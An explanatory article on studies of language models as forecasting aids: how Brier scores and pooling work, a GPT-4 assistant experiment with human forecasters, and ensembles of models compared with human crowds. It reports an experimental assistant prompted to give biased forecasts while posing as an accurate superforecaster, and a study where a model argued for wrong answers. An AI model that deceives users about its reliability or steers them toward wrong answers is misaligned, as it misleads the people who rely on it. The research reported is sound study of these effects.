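# Language-model assistants and ensembles as aids to human forecasting

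## How forecasts are scored and why pooling them helps

Judgmental forecasting means predicting events by weighing evidence and assigning probabilities or numerical estimates, rather than relying on a statistical model alone. It covers questions that lack a consistent record of past data, such as whether any country will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. Much of what researchers know about it comes from forecasting tournaments, in which hundreds of people answer the same questions and the organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known. A few entrants consistently do well, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators called them superforecasters.

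Since 2023, researchers have given large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same exercise. Two studies from 2024 are central here. In one, people made forecasts with help from a GPT-4 assistant. In the other, researchers pooled the forecasts of twelve models and compared the result with a human crowd's. Understanding either study takes some knowledge of how researchers score forecasts and why a group's forecast so often beats those of its members.

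Forecasting questions call for either the probability of a yes-or-no event or a numerical estimate of a quantity. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the assistant study, gives an example of each: the probability that inflation will reach some level within twelve months, and the number of barrels in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve at the end of the year.

Either kind needs a deadline and a written rule for settling it, and the rule can matter a good deal. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) used a question from the public forecasting platform Metaculus on whether the US House would vote before October 1, 2023 on a Republican motion to remove its Speaker. The House voted on October 3, so the answer was No, and a forecast of 90% would have been badly wrong.

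### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The score on one question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any informed forecaster ought to score below 0.25.

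The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of an event is p. The expected score of a forecast f is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from chance in the outcome, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when f equals p. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90% scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, which is no better than a forecast of 50%.

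Because of that first term, Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a base rate (past frequency) of 5%. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and none on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One with no special knowledge of the rare events but a modest edge on the coin tosses scores about 0.10 and looks better. A score of 0.10 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the questions were and how others scored on them. Some studies sum the squared errors over every possible answer, which gives a scale from 0 to 2 and doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

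To score forecasts of quantities, researchers either measure how far the forecast was from the true value or divide the range of possible values into bins and ask for a probability for each. Errors in different units, such as barrels and percentage points, must be rescaled before they can be averaged, and the choice of rescaling can determine how much one large error counts.

### Why a pool beats its members

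Suppose N forecasters each give a number for the same thing. They are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and each one's error has variance s². Any two of them have an error correlation of r, the degree to which they err in the same direction on the same questions. The variance of the summed errors has N terms of size s² and N(N − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by N² gives the error variance of their average:

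s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

With twelve forecasters and r = 0, the variance of the average forecast's error is about 0.08s², because the errors are independent and mostly cancel. If r = 0.6, the variance rises to about 0.63s², and adding more people barely helps because it can never fall below 0.6s². Two independent forecasters reach 0.5s², so they do better than a crowd of any size with an error correlation of 0.6, if all are equally good individually.

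Shared bias is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it. If everyone has read the same misleading article and puts the chance 15 points too high, the average is also 15 points too high, however many forecasters there are. For this reason, Schoenegger and colleagues worried that giving many people the same assistant might draw them all towards one number, improving each forecast while making the group less useful.

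The formula assumes that forecasters are equally good, which is rarely true of real pools. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters, in which a score of zero means a tie and a negative score means the humans won. The ten best bots scored −0.26 when pooled, while all 274 scored −12.08. The other 264 bots were worse forecasters, and any diversity they added did not make up for that.

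Most researchers pool forecasts with the median, the middle value, rather than the mean. Platforms and surveys call this the crowd median. If five people say 5%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 90%, the mean is about 26% and the median is 12%, so one eccentric forecast or typing error has little effect on the median. The formula describes the mean exactly and the median only roughly, but the lesson about correlated errors applies to both. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the study of twelve pooled models, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) call the simple median "an unexpectedly powerful aggregation mechanism" and note that crowds often stay accurate even when their members' judgments are somewhat biased or correlated.

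### Which humans?

Claims that a model has matched "humans" can refer to at least four benchmarks. The easiest to match is a typical participant's score. A platform's crowd median is harder, since it pools many people's forecasts and usually beats most of them. A third benchmark is an individual superforecaster, someone with a record of exceptional accuracy. The median of a team of superforecasters or professionals is usually the hardest to match, because it combines skill with pooling.

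Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, collected two sets of pooled human forecasts on the same 200 questions. For the first, they recruited 500 members of the public, who answered 20 questions each. Every question got at least 40 answers, and the average was about 49. The median of those answers scored 0.121. For the second, they recruited 39 superforecasters, who forecast alone at first and later saw and discussed one another's reasoning. About eight superforecasters answered each question on average, though sometimes only three did, and their median scored 0.096. The best language model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, level with the public's median. It probably did better than the typical member of the public in the study, because the median is itself a pooled forecast.

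Whether models appear to forecast better than people can depend on which people they are compared with. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model on the same benchmark at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, on scores by then adjusted for question difficulty. Models had passed the public's median, which had fallen from second place to 22nd, but were still behind the superforecasters' median. A reader commenting on the institute's post objected that even the expert comparison was uneven, because it set a single model against a crowd. The objection is fair, and it also applies when someone compares an ensemble of models with one person.

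Human benchmarks also become outdated. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the Institute accounts for the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment emphasized this weakness in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but the criticism is valid. Wilson's contest, by contrast, used live professionals. The ten-person team's lead over the ten best bots was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every individual bot.

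### What a model already knows

A language model's forecast draws on its training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Without help, a model with a cutoff in January has no information about an election campaign that began in March. Developers can supply the missing news by putting background text in the prompt or by connecting the model to a search engine. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

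The same training data makes a model harder to test. If a question has already resolved, its answer may be in that data, and a good score then shows memory rather than foresight. Backtesting is meant to avoid this by asking the model to predict events that happened after its training cutoff, with its search engine limited to pages from before those events. It gives results in an afternoon instead of months, but Paleka and colleagues list several ways it goes wrong.

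Cutoff dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi once researchers told it that its cutoff was November, though they concede that the model may have guessed from earlier reports. Date limits on search engines can also let later information through. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's virology institute, which made sense only in light of the pandemic. A question's inclusion in the test can also reveal its answer. If someone asks a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 and tells it that the answer is already known, it can work out that the answer is No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

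Only questions that are still open when the model answers rule all this out, because nobody has the answer yet. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use such questions, as did both 2024 studies. The drawbacks are the wait for results and, usually, a small number of questions. Also, if people are betting on the same question on a public website, a model with search can find their forecast and repeat it, and its score will then reflect the crowd's skill more than its own.

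### The starting point in 2023

Forecasters were combining human and machine judgment before language models were useful for it. The most thorough attempt was SAGE, built for a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2024) describes its trial on 398 questions from April to November 2019. SAGE's machine forecasts came mainly from standard statistical methods that extend a series of past numbers into the future. The system showed these forecasts to some of its 547 human forecasters and also added them to the pool. On suitable questions, it gave one machine forecast as much weight as eight average human forecasters.

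SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method in a human-only control group. Little of that improvement came from adding machine forecasts to the pool. SAGE's winning method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on roughly twice as many people. The researchers later attributed about 97% of the gap to better pooling of human forecasts and the larger supply of them. Some of those people had seen the machine projections, which seemed to help a little. On questions where the strongest statistical model was available, their pooled forecasts were 6% better than those of people who had not seen the projections, though this effect was not statistically significant on its own. Individually, only the more skilled forecasters gained from seeing the projections.

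One SAGE result looks more promising. The best statistical model and the best human pool had similar average accuracy, but the correlation between their scores across questions was only 0.3, so they tended to fail on different questions. By the pooling formula, this should make combining them more useful, though a correlation between scores is not quite the r in that formula.

In the first direct test of a language model in a live tournament, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. They told it to act as a superforecaster and to consider base rates, gave it each question's background text, and recorded its first answer. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20, worse than the crowd median's 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of them. GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25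 it would have earned by always answering 50% (p = 0.23), but with so few questions the test could have detected only a large advantage. Although 843 people made at least one forecast in the tournament, a typical question had forecasts from only 37 at the time of the comparison.

Schoenegger and Park also tried combining GPT-4 with the crowd and got a score of 0.13. But they averaged the two scores rather than the forecasts, and an average of two scores can never beat the better one. Averaging the forecasts sometimes does, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-4's forecasts could have improved the crowd's.

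In 2023, it was reasonable to think that a language model alone was a poor forecaster. Schoenegger and Park suggested two ways to get better forecasts, which were to pool many different models or to let human forecasters work with one. By November 2026, however, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

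## What happened when people could consult a GPT-4 assistant

A few weeks after GPT-4 did poorly in the Metaculus tournament, Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether a model that forecasts badly by itself could still be worth consulting. They recruited 1,152 members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 991 after dropping those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot.

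On November 21, 2023, each participant forecast six quantities:

- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of American transport shares, on December 29
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea across the Mediterranean in December
- the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, on December 31
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on December 31
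- the number of AI papers posted in December on arXiv, a website for research papers
- the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble on December 30

Participants could type any number. Everyone earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The draw reduced the temptation to guess wildly in the hope of finishing first.

### The three chatbots

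The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with its own chatbot on a page that looked like ChatGPT. Participants had to send at least one message. After that, they could use the chatbot as much as they wanted, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages.

Two of the groups used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. Its training data ended in April 2023 and it had no internet access, so it had no information about the seven months before the forecasts. In one group it served as the superforecasting assistant, with instructions to find similar past events, start from their base rates, adjust for current information and give a best estimate with a range around it. The prompt also listed Tetlock's "ten commandments" of superforecasting, such as breaking a hard problem into easier ones.

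The other group got the noisy assistant, whose prompt described it as "a biased forecaster with a track record of terrible predictions". Its instructions were to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make each forecast very different from any historical trend. It was also supposed to hide all this and pose as an accurate superforecaster. Both assistants had to give numbers.

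The control group used DaVinci-003, a smaller and older OpenAI model instructed to be helpful but provide no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues worried that people with no chatbot would rush through the questions, which would make the assistants look better than they were. They also considered DaVinci-003 roughly as capable as the free chatbots of the time. These are fair reasons, but as a result nobody in the experiment worked without a chatbot.

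### Measuring the errors

The error on each question was the distance between the forecast and the true value, in the question's own unit. To make the questions comparable, the researchers trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, and then capped the result at three standard deviations. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. If the control group's errors on the migrant question had a standard deviation of 20,000 people, a forecast that was 10,000 too high would score 0.5.

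The researchers preregistered a plan to trim only the control group, but they trimmed all three groups because a few absurd entries otherwise dominated the averages, and groups differed by up to a thousandfold on some questions. The change looks sensible, and they disclose it in the revised paper, but the main result depends on a choice they made after seeing the data.

The figures below come from the revised version of Schoenegger and colleagues' paper, posted in August 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. In their first preprint, posted in February 2024, they reported average errors of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.60 and a 23% gain for the superforecasting assistant, and described the trimming as preregistered.

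### Both assistants helped, and the bad one helped as much

The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy assistant. Relative to the control group, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 24% and the noisy assistant by 28%, and both reductions are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference of 0.04 between the two assistants is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.11).

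The researchers also put the six questions directly to the two assistants. The superforecasting assistant's answer was closer to the truth on all six.

| Question | Error, control group | Error, superforecasting group | Error, noisy group | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport shares | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
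| 2. Migrants | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| 4. Flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| 5. AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| 6. Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

Both GPT-4-Turbo groups stay at least 18% ahead of the control group no matter which single question is left out of the analysis.

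The ranking of the two assistants depends much more on which questions are included. Without Question 3, on Bitcoin's hash rate, the average errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 for the superforecasting group and 0.47 for the noisy group. Error is then about 40% lower than the control group's with the superforecasting assistant (the published paper says 41%) and 29% lower with the noisy one, and the difference between the assistants becomes significant (p = 0.024). The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after seeing the results, so its p-value should be trusted less than the preregistered ones. If Question 1 is left out instead, the assistants tie at 0.69.

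Question 3 asked for Bitcoin's hash rate in terahashes per second, a unit few people know, and the correct answer was in the hundreds of millions. The median forecast in the noisy group was about a hundred thousand times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars. People in the noisy group were at most half as likely as the others to enter a number that could have been a price. Another possibility is that participants mixed up the units, since people often quote the hash rate in exahashes, each of which is a million terahashes.

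The researchers say they don't know why the noisy assistant protected people from this mistake. The superforecasting assistant's own answer was only 49% too low, so anyone who copied it in the right unit would have done well, but evidently many people in that group did not.

But confusion over Bitcoin can't explain everything, because the noisy group also did better on Question 1, with an error of 0.41 against 0.66, and on Question 4, with 0.03 against 0.15. The scoring also contributes, as the question about flights shows. The control group's errors there had a standard deviation about two and a half times their mean, which suggests that a minority of forecasts missed by enormous amounts. Those misses stretch the scale so far that a forecast 46% too high scores only slightly worse than one 4% too low, which means people scored well mostly by avoiding absurd answers.

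### Better individuals, possibly a worse crowd

Absurd answers have less effect on a group's median forecast, so the crowd results could differ considerably from the individual ones. Averaged over all six questions, the error of the medians was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 for the superforecasting group and 0.41 for the noisy group. On these figures, the noisy assistant improved the pooled forecast, and the superforecasting assistant made no clear difference.

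But the hash-rate question accounts for about three quarters of the control group's error of 0.55. Without it, the errors are 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the superforecasting group and 0.28 for the noisy group. The noisy assistant then nearly doubles the crowd's error, though it cut the average individual's error by 29% on the same five questions.

An assistant can make individual forecasts more accurate on average while making their median less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and five unaided people guess 10, 80, 105, 130 and 1,000. Their average error is 209, but their median is 105, off by only 5. Five others consult an assistant that tends to guess high, and they guess 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150. Their average error is only 40, but their median is 140, off by 40. The assistant prevented wild guesses, which had little effect on the median, but it also pushed everyone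 to the same side of the truth, and taking the median can't correct that.

The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.28 is the error of the group's median forecast or the median of its members' errors. In the second case, it describes a typical participant rather than a pooled forecast. That would arguably be a worse result, because the noisy assistant would have made the typical person less accurate on those five questions and lowered the average error only by preventing a few very large ones.

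Schoenegger and colleagues call themselves "largely agnostic" about the assistants' effect on crowds and reject only the idea that it is consistently harmful. That seems right for the superforecasting assistant. The result without the hash-rate question is a reason to worry about biased advice, but it is exploratory. It is unclear whether anything similar happens outside experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no detectable influence of language models on the crowd's forecasts, but its test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

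### Who gained, and on which questions

In studies of consultants, call-centre workers and programmers, AI help had mostly benefited the less skilled. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for the same pattern among forecasters and did not find it. The estimated difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters was almost exactly zero for both assistants (p = 0.951 and p = 0.985).

The skill measure was very crude. Before the main task, participants gave probabilities for three events by the end of the year: US petrol rising above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere in the world, and Mike Johnson losing the speakership of the House. They also guessed the average answer that other participants would give. The researchers ranked participants on both tasks, combined the rankings and labelled the top half more skilled. An earthquake of that size within six weeks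 is a near certainty, so that question mainly identified people who didn't know how common such earthquakes are. In the control group, the "skilled" half was not significantly more accurate on the six main questions (p = 0.232). Because the measure barely predicts accuracy, it can't show much about whom the assistants help, and the paper goes too far in counting this result as evidence against the pattern found in other jobs.

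The results on question difficulty are no firmer. A tenth of the control group rated how hard the questions were, and they rated the migrant and hash-rate questions hardest. Neither assistant's benefit differed significantly between these two questions and the other four. When the researchers removed the hash-rate question, the noisy assistant appeared to help less on hard questions (p = 0.004). But the migrant question was then the only hard one left, and the noisy assistant's own forecast for it was 471% too high, so the result may be due more to that forecast than to difficulty.

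### Why did the assistants help?

The simplest explanation is that people copied the assistants' numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues noted in the first preprint that participants asked for forecasts in the chat logs, but did not report how many adopted the answers. If everyone had copied, the superforecasting group should have won on all six questions, but it won on only three. Those were the questions on migrants, AI papers and the rouble, where the noisy assistant's own forecasts were furthest off, by 70% or more. The noisy group won on the other three, where its assistant was off by 57% or less. There is a one in twenty chance that six questions would line up like this by luck, but the pattern suggests that participants' answers followed the advice to some extent.

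Another possibility is that the assistants mainly gave people a sense of scale. *Metrics and Mappings* (Brown and Siegler, 1993), a paper on how people estimate real-world quantities, separates knowledge of a quantity's general range from knowledge of how particular cases rank within it. Most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so a chatbot whose figure is 50% too high still saves them from being wrong by a factor of a hundred. This fits well with the revised paper's finding that most of the noisy group's advantage came from having fewer forecasts at the cap on extreme errors. It would also explain how a chatbot told to be terrible could help, because its figures were often wrong but seldom absurd. If this is the main reason, the assistants served more as a reference book than as a forecaster, and showing people last month's figure might have helped just as much,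 but the experiment had no group that tested this.

Schoenegger and colleagues think instead that the conversation itself helped, because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a model leads people to think harder about the question. This may be part of the explanation, but the results for the noisy assistant count against it. That assistant's instructions were to acknowledge no uncertainty, argue only one side and dismiss contrary evidence, which seems unlikely to encourage careful thought, yet its users improved just as much overall. In the first preprint, the researchers also claimed that having a human in the loop significantly improves a language model's forecasts, but they dropped this claim from the revised version. The study never scored the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as the participants', so it can't show whether the humans improved on them.

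All these explanations are hard to separate because the control model, DaVinci-003, was both weaker than GPT-4-Turbo and instructed not to forecast. Either difference could account for the gain. Two more groups would have helped, one using GPT-4-Turbo instructed not to forecast and one using DaVinci-003 without that restriction.

The assistants may even have been no better than working alone. If chatting with an unhelpful DaVinci-003 distracted or misled the control group, its error would have been higher than that of people working alone, and the comparison would overstate the assistants' benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out that the assistants did harm overall, though they think this unlikely. Their view seems reasonable for the superforecasting assistant, given how large some of the gains were.

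### What "even a biased adviser helps" can mean

When people knew little about a quantity, they made smaller errors on average with a capable model that offered numbers than with a weak model that refused to, even when the capable model was instructed to be biased. The large sample of people makes this convincing for the six questions asked. It is much weaker evidence about other questions, because the p-values reflect the number of participants and there were only six questions. All six asked for a number that would be known within about six weeks, and most concerned something with a published history. Results could easily differ for yes-or-no questions about wars or elections.

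Bad advice can still lower people's accuracy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that did include people working alone. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and about a third of the questions were forecasts. Those working alone got 70.2% right. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Their accuracy was 82.4% when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, although they knew that its input might not be helpful.

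The results of the two experiments are more compatible than they first seem. The noisy assistant was told to be extreme, but it wasn't given the right answers and told to steer people away from them. A forecast of flights that was 46% too high could still move a participant closer to the truth. When a question has only two possible answers, a push towards the wrong one can't help in this way. A biased assistant is therefore likely to be most dangerous when people already have a fair idea of the answer and the advice can only move them away from it.

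## Pooling the forecasts of several models

GPT-4 forecast alone when it did poorly in the 2023 Metaculus tournament. Human crowds do well because their members' errors partly cancel, and the errors of different models might cancel too. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in Study 1 of *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* by comparing an LLM ensemble (several models whose forecasts are pooled) with the human crowd in a later Metaculus tournament.

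### Twelve models and 31 questions

The researchers wanted a varied group, so they chose twelve models from companies in six countries, ranging in size from 7 billion to an estimated 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some were closely related. For example, they included GPT-4 both with and without the Bing search engine. Only three of the twelve could search the internet.

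The study used 31 yes-or-no questions from the tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions covered subjects from conflict in the Middle East to Indian air quality. The researchers asked every model each question three separate times within 48 hours of the question opening. Their prompt gave the question's background and resolution rule and told the model to act as a superforecaster, consider similar past events, weigh the reasons on each side and state a probability.

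The researchers queried twelve models three times on each of 31 questions, which should have produced 1,116 forecasts. They got 1,007 because some interfaces failed, Google changed the model behind its Bard chatbot, and a few models refused certain questions, presumably because of content restrictions. The ensemble's forecast on each question was the median of the available forecasts.

The researchers recorded the human crowd's median forecast on Metaculus at the end of the day on which the models answered, or a day later if the question had opened that day. The 925 human forecasters mentioned in the abstract are all the people who made at least one forecast anywhere in the tournament, so the median on a question only a day or two old probably came from far fewer.

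The ensemble scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. The ensemble was significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 (p = 0.026), and did not differ significantly from the human crowd (p = 0.850).

| Forecaster | Internet search | Brier score | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | Yes | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | Yes | 0.19 | 0.071 |
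| Falcon-180B | No | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | No | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | No | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B | No | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | No | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Coral | Yes | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble | – | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Human crowd | – | 0.19 | – |

The last column measures calibration. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. To compute the index, the researchers sorted forecasts into bins by probability, squared the gap between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, and averaged the squares, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. The ensemble's 0.041 corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points, and GPT-4's 0.075 to about 27.

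Schoenegger and colleagues call this poor calibration, and that seems right for most of the individual models. The ensemble's figure is harder to judge, because with only 31 outcomes spread evenly over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an index of about 0.03 by chance. A better calibration index also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. GPT-4 had a worse index than the ensemble but a better Brier score, because it better separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

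The models' forecasts also leaned towards "yes", averaging 57% when only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved that way. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. Their significance test shows only that the forecasts averaged more than 50%, which would be no fault if most of the events had happened. An average of 57% implies about 18 Yes answers, and a shortfall of four could easily be luck. The tendency towards round numbers is clearer, with 38 forecasts at exactly 50% and none at 49% or 51%.

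### How much the tie is worth

A test may find no significant difference between two forecasters because it had too few questions. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap that runs from an ensemble lead of about 0.07 to a human lead of about 0.09. A human lead of 0.03 would matter in practice, and the same test would need more than 400 questions to detect it reliably. The test also treated the two crowds' scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Comparing the scores question by question would probably have been more sensitive.

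Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which they had not preregistered, to check whether the data ruled out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The ensemble passed with a margin of 0.081. They set that margin by a statistical convention, half the standard deviation of the scores, rather than by judging how large a difference matters in forecasting.

FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, criticized this margin in September 2024. It declared a conflict of interest, since much of its own work would be obsolete if simple prompting could match skilled humans. Its main argument is that the margin is wide enough to include someone who knows nothing, because the human crowd scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The margin is also wider than the gap between the median forecast of superforecasters (0.146) and that of all participants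 on the platform Good Judgment Open (0.195), which Tetlock's work treats as important.

The criticism of the margin is right, though forecasting 50% on every question would not have passed the test. Passing requires good evidence that the true gap is smaller than 0.081, and 31 questions are too few to provide it when the observed gap is 0.06. The published paper came out two months after the critique. It concedes that the margin is wide and that the small number of questions is a substantial limitation, but its title still says that the ensemble's accuracy rivals the crowd's.

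The human benchmark was also weak. On the published figures, the crowd did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% (p ≈ 0.09), because its scores varied widely between questions. Its members had little time to gather information, and on 15 of the 31 questions they could not yet see the crowd's pooled forecast.

The study also does not show that pooling caused the ensemble's success. The ensemble did better than nine of its twelve members, whose scores average 0.23, but none of these differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, numerically better than both the ensemble and the humans. Using only GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, would have given a better score with less effort, though with 31 questions this could also be luck. Only Coral stood out statistically, scoring worse than several other models.

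FutureSearch also reasonably objected that nine of the models could not look anything up, so the median would usually miss recent news. But search made no visible difference in this study. GPT-4 did about equally well with and without it, and Coral, which had search, came last. FutureSearch's own trial suggests that a model with search may not use it when it needs to. When FutureSearch gave the study's prompt to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and asked whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, the model did not check whether they already had.

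The study used only live questions, so the common criticism that answers could have leaked to the models in advance does not apply. Metaculus's synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the study among those with leakage, but the FutureSearch critique it cites made no such charge against the study. A smaller concern is that, on some questions, the three models with search might have found and copied the crowd's published median, but they were too few to move the ensemble's median far.

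### What makes a pool of models gain

The pooling formula implies that a second forecaster helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Asking one model the same question again gives slightly different answers, because chatbots generate words partly at random, but the model's knowledge and tendencies stay the same. Pooling different models should therefore help more than pooling repeated answers from one model.

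Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared the two approaches on estimation rather than forecasting. Three models from different companies used photographs to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects, and the prices of Amazon products, with 100 items of each kind. For the two weight tasks, the researchers also asked each model 75 times per image at five levels of randomness. The median of one answer from each of the three models beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Adding the randomised repeats cost more and did not significantly improve the estimates. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high. Such errors may be less alike than forecasting errors, since models that draw on the same news can all miss the same surprise.

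Human teams tend to forecast better when their members confer before pooling their forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether this also helps language models, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for bots. In groups of three, each model forecast alone, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some groups contained one of each model and others three copies of the same model. The researchers also summarised background information from Metaculus comments, and either gave all of it to every member or split it among them.

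They scored each group's median by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A lower score is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before conferring | After conferring | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
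| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Conferring improved the mixed groups by about 4% but did not help the copies, which if anything got slightly worse. The evidence is weak because the study was a backtest and only one of the four results is significant, and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The scores before conferring may be more useful. The mixed groups were ahead of the copies by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with split information, at least as much as they then gained by conferring. The researchers did not test that difference, but it suggests that someone with access to three good models gets most of the benefit by taking the median of their forecasts.

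Weak members can make a pool worse, as they did in the summer 2026 Metaculus contest. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, examined the team size at which this decline began in the spring contest, which had 173 bots. Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions, then used another set to compare teams of different sizes with professional human forecasters. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, where zero is a tie. Teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. The twelve-model ensemble of 2023 had the same problem, since most of its members were much weaker than GPT-4 but counted equally in the median.

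Builders of forecasting bots have reached similar conclusions. Metaculus's synthesis recommends pooling three to seven runs across different model families, and one successful open-source bot includes xAI's Grok because its errors differ from the other models'. The synthesis also reports that correcting calibration afterwards, by adjusting the probabilities with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

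### Machines against the best humans

The models in the 2023 ensemble are long out of date, and researchers now compare machines with superforecasters and professionals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, and the authors projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute announced that models had probably reached parity.

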